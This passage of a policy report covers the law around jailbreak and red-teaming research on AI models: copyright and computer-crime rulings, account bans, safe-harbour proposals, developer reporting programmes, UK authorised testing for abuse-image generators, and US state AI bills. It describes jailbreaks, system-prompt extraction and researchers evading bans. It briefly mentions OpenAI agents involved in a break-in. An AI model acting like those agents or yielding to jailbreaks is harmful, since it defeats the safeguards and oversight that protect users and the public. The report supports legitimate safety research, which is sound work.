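| Account checks | Opening a new account after a ban, or using a colleague's | A login does control access, but using valid login details does not circumvent it |
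| Limits on the number of requests | Spacing requests out, or changing network address | The limit does not control access, and spacing requests out is closer to obeying it |
| Filters and refusal training | Jailbreak prompts, or training the model further | These do not control access, and a jailbreak prompt probably does not circumvent them |

Unlike a password check, which accepts only the right password, a safety filter lets through an almost unlimited variety of prompts and blocks relatively few. It also misses some content it should block even when nobody is attacking it. The Register cited a study in which OpenAI's filters missed 60% of phishing-related content without any jailbreak.

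She added that a model seems to process a jailbreak prompt like any other. The prompt may defeat the filter's purpose, but it does not switch off or damage the filter. If the user gets into trouble, it is because the platform thinks they broke its terms of service.

The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a Commerce Department agency consulted on the exemptions, agreed with her about accounts and request limits but not about every jailbreak. Developers often give a model hidden instructions, called a system prompt, and train it not to reveal them. NTIA thought a jailbreak that extracts these instructions does circumvent a protection. Section 1201 fits this case better than most jailbreaks because the user obtains text the developer had already written rather than a newly generated answer.

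The Register's view weakens the argument Microsoft made two months later, that people who got past its content filters had circumvented protections on its software. But she called parts of the evidence thin, and a court could disagree with her. If one did, researchers would have no exemption to rely on. She warned, however, that granting an exemption might have implied that every jailbreak outside it was illegal.

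Harley Geiger, who argued for the exemption on behalf of the Hacking Policy Council, considered the outcome good news overall. He and Tanvi Chopra write in the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office* that a researcher threatened with a section 1201 lawsuit may now have grounds to call the threat bogus. They add that breaking encryption to study an AI system for reasons other than security probably remains illegal.

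The Section 1201 exemption for security research will probably continue until 2030. In October 2026 the U.S. Copyright Office said the Register of Copyrights intended to recommend renewing every existing exemption except one for medical device repair (*Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle*). But the security exemption covers only researchers who lawfully acquired the device or have the system owner's permission, so it does little for someone who tests ChatGPT without OpenAI's consent.

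### Account bans and computer-crime law

The Register also refused the exemption because she thought it would not solve the researchers' problem. Even if section 1201 did not exist, the companies could still close researchers' accounts.

Most developers' terms prohibit jailbreaking, whatever the reason. Under OpenAI's terms in 2024, for example, users were not allowed to "bypass any protective measures or safety mitigations". A company has little to gain from suing over a violation, but it can close an account within minutes. A researcher may then also lose access for unrelated work.

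The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act is a further risk, mainly for researchers who return to a service after a ban. The Copyright Office does not consider opening a new account to be circumvention, but a court might well consider it unauthorised access.

In 2022 the Justice Department told federal prosecutors to decline cases against good-faith security research. But the policy gives defendants no right they can enforce in court, as disclose.io's *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* (2026) points out. It also does not stop companies from suing researchers. The department defines good-faith research as work on a "security flaw or vulnerability", which might not cover testing an AI model for bias or dangerous chemistry advice.

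HackerOne asked the department to clarify how the policy applies to AI. The company's chief legal officer, Ilona Cohen, said the policy "doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research", according to CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support 'good faith' AI research*.

### A legal and a technical safe harbour

*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) asked developers to make two voluntary promises. Over 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter supporting the idea.

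The first promise is a legal safe harbour, in which the developer agrees not to sue anyone who does good-faith research under its published rules. The developer treats the work as authorised under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, makes no claim under section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, and waives any terms of service that would forbid the research. If someone else sues, the developer makes it known that the researcher acted in good faith.

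The second promise, a technical safe harbour, protects their accounts. The developer makes all reasonable efforts not to penalise good-faith research, and restores any accounts it has closed by mistake. It could do this in one of two ways:

- Review in advance. Universities or non-profits decide which researchers get access, and each uses its own API key. The organisation is responsible for any misuse under its key.
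- Review afterwards. The developer can still suspend accounts, but has to explain its decisions and offer an appeal, preferably to independent reviewers.

In return, researchers test only the systems the rules cover and report flaws promptly. They keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days. They must not disrupt services or deliberately access other people's data, and if they come across such data, they stop, report it and delete their copies.

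Longpre and colleagues' most important condition for the legal promise is that the company must not be the only judge of whether a researcher acted in good faith. In 2024, both Anthropic and Meta reserved "final and sole discretion" over that judgment in their research policies. A researcher whose results embarrassed the company could hardly rely on a promise made on those terms.

### What the companies offer

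In response to an early draft of the proposal, OpenAI extended its legal safe harbour beyond traditional security research to include "academic model safety research", though Longpre and colleagues found it unclear what this covered. Other companies were more reluctant. *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers* (Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre, 2024) reports that several had indicated they would not change their policies until the government made them.

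By August 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic were the only frontier developers with a concrete route for reporting jailbreaks, according to Barton-Cooper and Gleave. Several of these routes require researchers to sign a non-disclosure agreement, a contract to keep their findings secret.

| Developer | How to report a jailbreak | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, cyber | Open programme for Fable 5 | Anyone can report, without an NDA or payment; researchers may tell other affected developers, and may publish once they have agreed the timing |
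| Anthropic, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Bug bounty | Anthropic must accept the researcher, who signs an NDA and needs consent to disclose even fixed jailbreaks |
| OpenAI, the same weapons | Bug bounty | OpenAI must accept the researcher; the NDA covers all prompts, answers and findings |
| Google | Feedback buttons and a legal complaint form in the product | No guarantee of a reply or a fix |
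| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | An email address | No formal programme for jailbreaks |
| Meta | Jailbreaks excluded from its disclosure programme | |

Anthropic's cyber programme comes closest to what Longpre and colleagues asked for, at least on publication. Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute this openness to outside pressure, because Anthropic set up the programme after the June export order. They see no sign that the conditions differ because of how severe the risks are. Secrecy is easier to justify for weapons, since a leaked answer could help someone kill many people. But this does not justify requiring a researcher to get consent before mentioning a jailbreak that Anthropic has already fixed.

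Google is a partial exception. According to *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), Google's bug bounty accepts three of the four kinds of prompt attack that the company defines, but sends reports of prohibited content elsewhere. Google has argued that disclosure programmes are a poor fit for jailbreaks because fixing jailbreaks takes long-term work across several disciplines. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some methods let developers block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing only a few examples.

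In January 2026 HackerOne (2026) launched the Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor, a standard promise that any company on its platform can adopt. It covers testing specific to AI systems, including attempts to get past a model's safeguards. Companies that adopt it agree not to take legal action and to support researchers if others sue them over authorised work. HackerOne's *Safe Harbor* states that a company should not decide alone whether someone acted in good faith, and cannot withdraw the protection afterwards. Longpre and colleagues wanted the legal promise to include these limits.

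But the HackerOne promise has gaps. HackerOne switches on its older safe harbour for traditional security research by default, but companies have to opt in to the AI version. They still decide which products researchers may test, so a company could adopt the promise and leave out its main model. In its explanation, HackerOne discusses legal action but does not mention account bans or name any companies that have adopted the AI version.

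### Evidence of a chilling effect

A chilling effect occurs when legal threats and bans deter researchers from lawful work. Longpre et al. say their own evidence of this is weak because it comes from informal discussions among themselves and their colleagues, not from a survey. Everyone they talked to had chosen to do safety research, so the discussions left out people who had been too worried to start.

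"A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming" reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney suspended accounts during public-interest research. The paper omits most of the details to keep the researchers anonymous, so outsiders cannot tell how many people were affected or why. The best-documented case is Reid Southen, an artist and co-author of the paper, who had shown that Midjourney's image generator could reproduce copyrighted images. Midjourney banned him repeatedly without refunding his subscriptions, but he opened two more accounts and finished the project.

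In another case, researchers did cut back their work. Deng and colleagues left Baidu's Ernie chatbot out of the main jailbreak tests in their 2024 study, *MasterKey*, partly because Ernie worked best in Chinese and partly because Baidu suspended accounts after repeated failed attempts. They tested Ernie only on a small scale. They reported no such trouble with chatbots from OpenAI, Microsoft and Google.

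Both cases involve bans rather than lawsuits. The Register looked for research abandoned because of section 1201 and found no specific example. She did not require proof of a threatened lawsuit, but thought researchers needed some objective reason to fear one. NTIA was more willing to believe academics who said the law discouraged them. It pointed out that section 1201 can carry heavier penalties than a breach of contract, so the fear of a lawsuit may add to the fear of a ban.

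The rules have not stopped jailbreak research in general. Longpre and colleagues themselves cite about 20 studies from 2023 and early 2024 that found weaknesses in released models. Much more work has appeared since, including MLCommons' test of 39 models. The Register noted that several studies covered ChatGPT, Claude or Google's Bard without apparent repercussions.

Klyman and colleagues reply that much of this research comes from groups with direct ties to the companies they assess. They believe thousands of less well-connected researchers may be unwilling to take the risk. This is plausible, since a well-known professor can probably get a ban reversed with one email. But they give no figures for how many have held back.

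The effect may be easier to see in the choice of models than in the number of papers. In 2024 Longpre and colleagues found that most independent red-teaming concentrated on Meta's Llama models, which researchers can run on their own computers without risking a ban, and on OpenAI's models, where enforcement was often lax. But researchers also chose Llama because they could examine its internals, and OpenAI because it had the most users. Comparing similar hosted models with strict and lax enforcement would be a better test.

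In 2024, bug bounties mostly covered traditional security flaws, but OpenAI and Anthropic now also pay for some jailbreaks. However, requiring a non-disclosure agreement (NDA) can discourage people from taking part. When OpenAI announced a bounty for biological jailbreaks of GPT-5.5, one user of the forum Hacker News wrote that the subject was "very much within my areas of interest" but that signing an NDA was "a lot to ask". The bounties may therefore lead to more testing while making less of it public.

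Companies have suspended some researchers, and the risk of suspension has limited at least one study. The evidence suggests that independent researchers also avoid certain models and topics, but nobody has shown how much research this has prevented. The evidence that they do so because they fear lawsuits, rather than bans, is even weaker. If bans are the main deterrent, a legal safe harbour alone will not help much, as Longpre and colleagues also recognise.

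### How researchers could report jailbreaks

Protecting researchers from lawsuits is of limited use if nobody reads their reports. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest that SpaceXAI's silence about the Grok jailbreak may reflect legal caution as well as a lack of staff. If a developer acknowledges a dangerous jailbreak and someone later uses it to cause harm, the victims' lawyers could cite the acknowledgement to argue that the company was negligent.

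Barton-Cooper and Gleave want developers to make four changes immediately:

- limit NDAs to full prompts and harmful answers, so that researchers can describe their work in general terms after a fix or an agreed delay, and can tell governments and other affected developers
- publish the criteria for rating a jailbreak's severity, ideally with an appeal to an independent expert
- accept reports all year round and for all serious harms, instead of running short programmes on narrow topics
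- regularly share jailbreaks and fixes with other developers

For the longer term, they propose an independent clearinghouse. It would check who is submitting a report, rate the jailbreak, notify every affected developer and the relevant government bodies at the same time, and give the developers a limited period to fix it. It would then help the researcher publish, pay a reward funded by the developers, and release statistics on how long each fix took. They model it on the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University, which has done similar work for software flaws since 1988.

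A clearinghouse would be especially useful for universal jailbreaks, because the same technique often works on several companies' models. However, it would need strong security, because attackers would want to steal its collection of working jailbreaks. A waiting period would be of little use for open-weight models, because their developers cannot fix copies that people have already downloaded.

*FLARE-AI* deals with a narrower problem, getting reports to the right people. For this project, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues compared 12 existing reporting systems and consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations. Many AI researchers did not know that OpenAI and Anthropic accepted reports. Only three of the 12 systems allowed anonymous reports. The forms ranged from seven fields for OpenAI's bug bounty to 53 for one run by MITRE, a US research organisation.

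Their open-source tool has only six required fields and asks further questions depending on the answers. It then produces a standard report that the researcher can send to several developers, coordinators and incident databases at once, or download and pass on privately. This saves researchers from entering the same information repeatedly. The team developed the tool with input from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, among others. However, developers do not have to act on the reports, and using the tool does not protect researchers from a ban.

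### Whether attackers could hide behind a safe harbour

Morgan Reed of the App Association told the Copyright Office that researchers should get a company's consent before testing its model. He called someone who doesn't "essentially a potentially malicious hacker" and argued that the researchers were really asking for protection from liability after the fact.

Longpre and colleagues want protection to be decided after the fact, because by then there is evidence of what the person did. A researcher can show that they reported the jailbreak promptly and kept it confidential. Someone who used the answers to commit fraud cannot meet the conditions, and the developer can still sue them. This is a good reply as far as lawsuits are concerned, because an attacker would gain very little from a promise not to sue and would have to report the jailbreak to get it.

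The objection is stronger against the technical safe harbour, because the developer has to decide whether to suspend an account before it knows what the user will do with the answers. If it never suspended people who called themselves researchers, attackers would call themselves researchers too. Both kinds of review limit this risk but have drawbacks. An account can stay closed during an appeal, so an honest researcher may lose weeks of work. Review in advance avoids this interruption but favours people whom a university or non-profit will vouch for. The Register also raised the concern that unauthorised testing on a company's servers uses computing power that the company has to pay for.

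Klyman and colleagues go too far when they say safety testing "does not entail additional safety risks". They are right that hostile governments will look for the same flaws anyway. But a tester may obtain dangerous instructions, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave warn that publishing a powerful jailbreak before the developer fixes it could help criminals. Someone could also extract a weapon recipe, keep it, and then report the jailbreak to qualify for legal protection.

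A rule from ordinary security research would reduce that last risk. Anthropic's disclosure policy, as quoted by CyberScoop, allows only the steps "minimally required" to prove that a flaw exists. For jailbreaks, this could mean stopping at the first convincing sign of dangerous help and deleting the answer after reporting it. The rule would be harder to apply to universal jailbreaks, since a researcher has to try many harmful requests to show a technique works on all of them. Developers could provide harmless test questions that the model is trained to refuse, so researchers could measure a jailbreak without collecting dangerous answers.

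*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) recommends "targeted" safe harbours for researchers and auditors, provided that auditors follow established best practices. It also aims to avoid a liability gap, in which nobody would be responsible if the testing caused harm. Draft guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology also recommends that developers offer a safe harbour to outside researchers who act in good faith, according to disclose.io, but the guidance is voluntary.

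A company can waive its own legal claims against researchers, but it cannot protect them from prosecution. Testing an image generator may itself be a crime, because some countries ban producing certain images for any purpose. Only one of the 12 reporting systems in the *FLARE-AI* survey gave any guidance on child sexual abuse material. Longpre and colleagues therefore want governments to issue clear rules for such testing and, where appropriate, to protect responsible testers by law.

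## The United Kingdom's authorised testers of illegal image generation

Sexual images of children are probably the most clearly defined output that AI developers try to block. UK law bans making or possessing them, with very few exceptions, so anyone testing whether a model can produce one may commit a serious crime if it does. In 2026 Parliament gave ministers the power to protect testers they approve, but they do not seem to have used it by November.

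### Why a safety test can be a crime

The main UK law, the Protection of Children Act 1978, covers indecent photographs of children and "pseudo-photographs", which look like photographs but may be computer-generated. A separate law bans possessing certain other sexual images of children, such as drawings. Courts can apply these definitions largely by looking at the image, whereas with an exploit or a recipe for a toxin they might have to work out how much it would help a criminal.

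This clarity does not help testers, because a tester who gets past an image generator's safeguards makes the same illegal image as an offender. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds abuse images online and gets them removed, warned that testers could commit an offence even if they created an image by accident (IWF, 2025).

The UK government's press release of November 2025 said that developers could not carry out safety tests at all, while the government's *Delegated powers memorandum* (2025) said that they were either "legally blocked" or faced "significant legal risk". The memorandum is probably more accurate, because some related tests are lawful. A developer can check whether a model makes sexual images of adults, or run forbidden requests through a text filter that is not connected to the image generator. But these tests can't show whether the complete system would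 stop a determined offender.

The IWF has run into this limit. In May 2026 it told the government that its analysts had found chatbot pages displaying images of known abuse victims (IWF, 2026). They could not test whether the chatbots had generated the images, because such testing was outside the charity's legal remit.

### What the testing defence would allow

The government announced the change on 12 November 2025 as an amendment to the Crime and Policing Bill. The bill already included a power to authorise tests for child abuse images. The Home Office minister Lord Hanson (2025) wrote in *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments* that the new version also covered extreme pornography, intimate images of people who had not consented, and advice on grooming children.

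The bill became law in April 2026 as the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*. Section 111 lets the Secretary of State make regulations that give authorised testers a defence to a list of offences. Testers could investigate whether someone has made or adapted a tool to produce prohibited material, which would suit investigators who find a suspicious model online. They could also test whether a tool can produce such material, which would suit a developer that wants to check a new model before release.

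The UK government's *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source* (2025) names AI developers and charities such as the IWF as possible testers, and the memorandum adds government staff. The Act does not limit who can qualify, so ministers could authorise a university laboratory or an independent researcher. Neither would have any protection until authorised.

The regulations can attach conditions to an authorisation, allow ministers to suspend or withdraw it, and require testers to pay fees to cover the scheme's running costs. They can also make breaking the conditions a crime punishable by a fine. The government promised to bring together experts in AI and child safety to help design safeguards meant to protect sensitive data, keep illegal images from leaking and support the wellbeing of the people who have to look at them.

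Parliament must approve the regulations but not each authorisation. The government argues that this will let it add testers quickly. This also lets ministers decide whom they trust, much as AI companies do when they vet users for verified access. Section 111 does not mention appeals, although the previous section, on age and consent checks for online pornography, does. The regulations could still provide for appeals.

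Section 111 came into force on 29 June 2026, but it protects nobody until ministers make the regulations. If they have not yet done so, a company that tests its model today faces the same legal risk as before the announcement a year ago. The defence will also apply only to offences under UK law. Many leading developers are American, and an employee who ran the same test in California would still have to comply with US law.

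### The figures behind the change

On the day of the announcement, the IWF published figures comparing January to October 2025 with the same months of 2024:

| AI-generated child sexual abuse material | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Reports | 199 | 426 |
| Images and videos | 6,459 | 5,560 |
| Images and videos in Category A, the most severe | 2,621 (41%) | 3,086 (56%) |
| Images of children aged two or under | 5 | 92 |

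The government's headline was that reports had more than doubled, but each report refers to a web page, which may contain one image or many, and the number of images and videos fell by 14%. The increase in severity was stronger evidence that the problem was getting worse.

IWF's *AI-generated child sexual abuse* (2026) counts 8,029 realistic AI images and videos in 2025. Of these, 3,440 were videos, up from 13 in 2024.

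The figures don't show how much testing would help, because they count what analysts found online and don't record which models produced it. According to Tech Policy Press' *How Congress Could Stifle The Onslaught of AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material*, many of the images come from open-source models whose training data contained images of real abuse. Testing cannot fix copies of these models that offenders have already downloaded. It could improve hosted models, and new open-weight models if their developers test them before release.

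Developers will also remain free not to test. The IWF welcomed the defence but wants a law that makes developers test every AI system for this risk before putting it on the market.

### The offence for image-generation tools

The Act also creates an offence aimed at the tools used to generate abuse images. Offenders take ordinary image models and train them further on abuse images or pictures of a particular child, according to the child abuse factsheet in the UK government's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* series. Some sell the adapted models to other offenders. UK law already banned the images but not these models. The IWF found one web page with links to models that featured the likenesses of 128 named victims.

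The new offence covers anyone who makes, adapts, possesses, supplies or offers to supply a "CSA image-generator", which is any "thing" made or adapted for creating child sexual abuse (CSA) images or for facilitating their creation. The maximum sentence is five years in prison. The offence had not come into force by late August 2026.

The government says the offence will not criminalise AI developers. The wording mostly supports this, because developers do not make general-purpose models to produce abuse images, even if a jailbreak can make the models do so. But the Act defines a "thing" to include "information in electronic form", which could cover the jailbreak. On a plain reading, a researcher who wrote and saved a prompt that gets an ordinary model to produce abuse images could be guilty of possessing an image generator, even if the prompt was for a safety test.

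The Act has defences for the intelligence agencies, for people working with the online safety regulator Ofcom, and for people who did not know or suspect what they had. A safety researcher might be able to use another defence, for anyone who acted to prevent, detect or investigate crime, but would have to prove it in court after being charged. Authorisation would settle whether the researcher had a defence before the test began, since section 111 also allows one for the image-generator offence.

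### What testers risk in the United States

US federal law also bans child sexual abuse material, but it is less clear which computer-generated images are illegal. In *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002), the Supreme Court struck down a ban on images that only appeared to show children, partly because nobody had abused a child to make them. Images that use a real child's likeness or are legally obscene can still be illegal. Lawfare calls the legal status of computer-generated material a complex statutory and constitutional question. Testers can't be sure in advance whether a model's output will be illegal.

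Developers can test whether a model produces lawful adult material, but they have no clear right to test whether it produces illegal images. US federal law offers a narrow defence to people who possess fewer than three such images and promptly destroy them or report them to law enforcement. This defence covers possession but not production, and a thorough test could easily produce more than two images.

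Riana Pfefferkorn, a policy fellow at Stanford University, has studied the legal risk. She wrote about it in the New York Times in January 2026, after xAI's Grok had generated sexualised images of people without their consent. Pixel Envy's *Adequate Red Teaming of A.I. Models Requires Better Policy* quotes her argument that US laws do not "adequately protect good-intentioned testers from prosecution" or correctly distinguish them from malicious users. She says this frightens companies away from rigorous testing.

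Prosecutors may have little interest in charging a company that carefully tests its own model, but the company's lawyers cannot rely on that, and an outside researcher has even less reason to take the risk. Tech Coalition's *How red teaming can help reduce child safety risks in generative AI* advises testers to imitate how offenders misuse systems while staying within the law, but testers of image generators often can't do both.

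Stanford research covered by Tech Policy Press recommends that Congress create a safe harbour so that companies can test their models for such material without fear of prosecution. Pfefferkorn also called for immediate hearings. According to Newser, she compared these testers to cybersecurity researchers, whom the Justice Department protected only in 2022, after major hacks by Russian adversaries. She wants a national law, which, unlike the department's policy, testers could rely on in court.

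The US proposal focuses on companies that test their own models, so independent researchers might gain little from it. The UK scheme could include them, but only if ministers approve them first. Prior approval is reasonable for material this harmful, because an offender caught with abuse images could otherwise claim they were testing a model.

### Whether authorisation would work for hacking and biology

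Authorisation suits abuse images because the ban stops almost nobody from doing legitimate work, so ministers need to exempt only a small number of testers. Information about hacking or biology, by contrast, is usually legal to possess, and most researchers do not need a defence for having it.

UK law restricts some of this information, but the restrictions generally depend on purpose. Section 58 of the Terrorism Act 2000 makes it an offence to collect or possess information likely to be useful to a terrorist, which could include weapon instructions from a jailbroken model. A person with a reasonable excuse, such as academic research, has a defence. Under the Computer Misuse Act 1990, liability for hacking tools depends on what the maker, supplier or buyer intended or, in some cases, thought likely to happen. Researchers can rely on these rules without applying to a minister, but an authorisation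 would give them more certainty.

To copy the image scheme, Parliament would first have to ban possession of certain exploits or biological instructions and then exempt approved people. Everyone else who works with the material would become an offender. The 2013 export control on intrusion software, as written, had a similar effect. The list of approved people would be long and, like the companies' verified access programmes, would probably still leave out many students and volunteers.

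The ban would be hard to define, too. A court may need specialists to judge whether a protein design is dangerous, and they may disagree. Banning an exploit also becomes less useful once attackers can easily get it elsewhere, as with Log4Shell, whereas an abuse image remains unacceptable even when other people already have copies.

The scheme might work for a few extreme outputs, such as complete instructions for producing a biological weapon, because very few people have a good reason to try to extract these from a commercial model. If Parliament banned possessing them outright, it could authorise named testers under strict conditions on storage and sharing. The ban would still have to exempt ordinary research on pathogens and toxins.

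Access to the model is the more common obstacle for most tests of hacking and biology. In November 2026, the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee reported in *Guardrails for growth* (2026) that AISI depends on developers' voluntary cooperation and has no guaranteed access to new models before release. The committee also found that the UK had not defined which AI harms and risks are acceptable. The month before, the government had proposed broad powers for itself to inspect AI companies and test their systems, according to Smith's *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (2026). Such powers would help the government's testers but would not stop a developer from closing an independent researcher's account.

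## Frontier AI bills that place duties on developers

No enacted law or pending bill appears to make jailbreaking itself an offence for the user. Some laws punish what people make or do with a model, and one US bill would penalise foreigners who get past a model's controls to copy it. But lawmakers who want to prevent AI misuse have mostly put duties on developers. These duties do not make researchers liable, though they may give developers another reason to refuse lawful security work.

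### How close the law comes to punishing users

British law makes it an offence to create fake intimate images of an adult without consent, or to ask for them. Osborne Clarke's *Regulatory Outlook* reports that both are becoming priority offences, so online platforms will have to take steps to stop the images from appearing. A user can break the law by asking, even if the chatbot refuses or has no safeguards to bypass.

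Michigan bill HB 4667 would create new criminal penalties for using AI to commit a crime, according to *Michigan lawmaker introduces AI misuse and ‘critical harm’ measures in Lansing* (2025). It would presumably not penalize a researcher who jailbreaks a model but commits no other crime.

A bill against copying models through distillation comes closest to penalizing the bypass. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026) defines a "model extraction attack" as taking a closed model's capabilities without permission to build or improve another model. The definition also requires that the attacker got around access controls, used false credentials or broke terms of service that forbid such copying. The government would identify the foreign groups responsible, which could then face sanctions.

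A jailbreak might count as bypassing the controls, but it would be an attack under the bill only if the user also wanted to build or improve another model, as some safety researchers do. A Canadian university that jailbroke Claude to collect training examples for its own safety filter might be covered, because the bill applies to any foreign person who carries out such an attack, not only to those in China or Russia.

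The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill unanimously. Maldonado (2026), in *How to Fix the AI Model Theft Bill Before It Becomes Law*, supports it but objects that terms of service are private contracts that change often and forbid much harmless conduct. She wants Congress to target account fraud combined with systematic copying, and to add safe harbours for academic research and legitimate security testing.

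Even proposals for new AI crimes have targeted suppliers. RPC's *Legislative proposal to criminalise unsafe AI chatbots* (2026) reports that the House of Lords voted in March to make it an offence to develop or supply a chatbot that produces certain content, though the law firm sees no immediate risk for developers.

### The ten state bills

*What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* covers ten bills in seven US states. Four of the bills had become law by late August 2026. The paper's publisher, disclose.io, campaigns for legal protection for security researchers, so it was looking for threats to them. It found that none of the ten bills makes researchers liable for anything or gives them a safe harbour.

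All ten concern large developers. Eight of them define the disasters that developers must plan for:

| Measure | Status in late August 2026 | Cyber risk it describes | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan HB 4668 | In committee | A cyberattack "conducted by or assisted by a foundation model" | Over 100 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage |
| Illinois HB 3506 | In committee | Same as Michigan | Same as Michigan |
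| California SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | A cyberattack by a model with no meaningful human oversight | Over 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage |
| New York RAISE Act and Illinois SB 315 | In force from January 2027 | Same as California | Same as California |
| Connecticut Public Act 26-15 | In force from October 2026 | Same as California, but only if the access is unauthorised | Same as California |
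| Massachusetts S 3228 | The two chambers are negotiating | Same as California | Same as California |
| New Jersey A 5275 / S 4446 | Pending | Does not name cyberattacks | 25 deaths |

The other two, both in New York, deal with how the state would set standards for developers and check that they comply.

### What Michigan's bill requires

Michigan Legislature's *House Bill No. 4668* (2025) applies to companies that have spent at least $100 million on computing power for their models within a year, including at least one model that cost $5 million or more. They would have to manage every "critical risk", meaning a foreseeable and material risk that their work will cause harm above the bill's threshold through one of four kinds of incident:

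- someone creates and releases a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- a model carries out or assists a cyberattack
- a model, with little human involvement, does something that would be a crime if a person did it deliberately or very carelessly
- another person causes harm in one of these ways, and the developer made this substantially easier or more likely

Most harm from a jailbreak would fall under the last of these, because the user causes it. A developer could use the words "substantially easier" to argue, as Anthropic did in June, that attackers could get the same help elsewhere. But it is unclear whether this condition also applies to a cyberattack that a model merely assists, since the bill lists such attacks as a separate kind of incident and does not define "cyberattack".

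Each company would have to publish a safety protocol and follow it. The protocol would have to explain how the company tests for misuse, what safeguards it has and how it judges their limits. The company would also have to publish a report every 90 days and hire an outside auditor every year. The state attorney general could seek up to $1 million for each violation, and could ask a court to step in if a critical risk were imminent.

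Bloomberg Government's *Michigan Bipartisan Bill to Restrict Advanced AI Faces Gridlock* (2025) described the bill as making companies liable for preventing cyberattacks. However, the bill only fines companies for failing to publish, follow or audit the protocol, or for misleading the public about it. It does not mention jailbreaks or require any minimum resistance to them, so a company with weak safeguards could comply by describing them honestly.

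The bill has made little progress since Representative Sarah Lightner introduced it in June 2025. The House sent it to a different committee on 19 March 2026, and LegiList's *HB 4668* shows no later action. The bill will lapse unless the legislature passes it before the 2025–2026 session ends. Its duties were to begin in January 2026, so lawmakers would also have to change the dates.

### How the duty could reach a penetration tester

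Suppose Michigan passed the bill, and a developer promised in its protocol to block exploit requests from unverified users. A penetration tester hired by a hospital then asks the model for an exploit. If the model answers, the auditor may record a breach of the protocol, and the state could seek a fine. If the model refuses, the customer is annoyed. The bill gives the developer no reason to check whether the hospital agreed to the test.

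A penetration test is very unlikely to cause 100 deaths, and disclose.io accepts that the bills, read literally, do not concern ordinary security work. But a developer cannot tell from a request how much damage will follow, so it has to restrict its model's general ability to write exploits. In draft guidance, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology acknowledges that filters may fail to distinguish security research from misuse, and suggests giving verified organisations access to such abilities first.

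The bill would allow the developer to include an exception for authorised testers in its protocol. The developer may not do so, however, and disclose.io calls its own conclusion an inference. Developers were already blocking such requests without any of these bills. When Hugging Face investigated the July break-in by OpenAI's agents, commercial models' safeguards blocked its first attempts at analysis, and its staff switched to an open-weight model on their own computers. The worry is that a legal duty would make developers less willing to loosen filters that are already too strict.

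California's wording is narrower than Michigan's because it covers only attacks that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight. It clearly excludes a tester who directs each step. An automated overnight scan of a client's network may lack that oversight, in which case only the damage threshold excludes the test from the definition.

Connecticut's law excludes authorised tests from its definition of a cyberattack, which is access "without authorization or in a manner that exceeds granted authorization" that damages data or a system, or makes them unavailable. Other states could easily copy this definition. But it only affects what developers must plan for, so a developer in Connecticut can still refuse a tester's request or close the tester's account.

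Under Michigan's bill, a company does not "deploy" a model when it uses the model, or makes it available, as far as is reasonably necessary to evaluate that model or others. This exception covers the developer's own tests and perhaps those of an outside evaluator the developer invites. It does not cover someone who uses the model to test a hospital's network, and it does not give anyone a right to test the model.

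The opening findings of Illinois's HB 3506 praise developers who make research easier for AI safety and security researchers, but the bill does not require developers to do this.

### What California, New York and the EU require

None of the three main sets of rules makes a jailbreak illegal. They differ in how much they ask of developers:

| | Resistance to jailbreaks | Outside evaluation | Protection for outside researchers |
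|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | No minimum; developers describe how they reduce catastrophic risks | Developers describe how they use outside assessors | None |
| New York RAISE Act | No minimum; developers publish a safety framework | Not yet mandatory; a pending bill would require outside verifiers | None |
| EU code of practice | Safeguards must be robust enough to withstand attacks such as jailbreaks | Normally required for the riskiest models | Developers promise not to retaliate against certain evaluators |

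SB 53 also requires the state to give the public a way to report critical safety incidents. A researcher could use it to report a disaster in progress, but a jailbreak that has not hurt anyone would probably not qualify. New York exempts accredited universities from developer duties when they do academic AI research. This exemption protects a university that builds its own model but does not cover jailbreaking someone else's, and independent researchers have no equivalent.

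California excludes risks from information that people can already find in a similar form from a source other than a foundation model. A separate bill before the Illinois General Assembly has a similar exclusion. Like Anthropic's severity scale, the exclusion sets aside help that attackers already have, but it is stricter because a developer could cite a textbook or a public scanner, not a rival's model. Anthropic's comparison with GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 would therefore not have helped it under this exclusion, though it could still have argued that the flaws in Amazon's report were publicly known.

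The European Commission published its code of practice for general-purpose models in July 2025. Companies can sign it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signing is voluntary, and Meta refused. For models that pose the most serious risks, signatories normally have to bring in qualified outside evaluators before release. After release, they must give independent evaluators free access, including to a version with the fewest safeguards.

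Signatories to the code also promise not to take legal or technical action against these evaluators for their tests or for publishing the results. In return, evaluators must not disrupt the service, misuse personal data or create a serious danger to the public, and they must follow the company's disclosure procedure. The company can normally delay publication by no more than 30 working days. These protections are close to the legal and technical safe harbours that Longpre and colleagues proposed, and neither US law offers anything similar.

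Companies choose the evaluators, which weakens the promise. They must publish their selection criteria, but the promise does not seem to protect someone who jailbreaks a model from an ordinary account. It may therefore help established research groups more than an independent researcher like Barton-Cooper, whom xAI had not invited to test Grok.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

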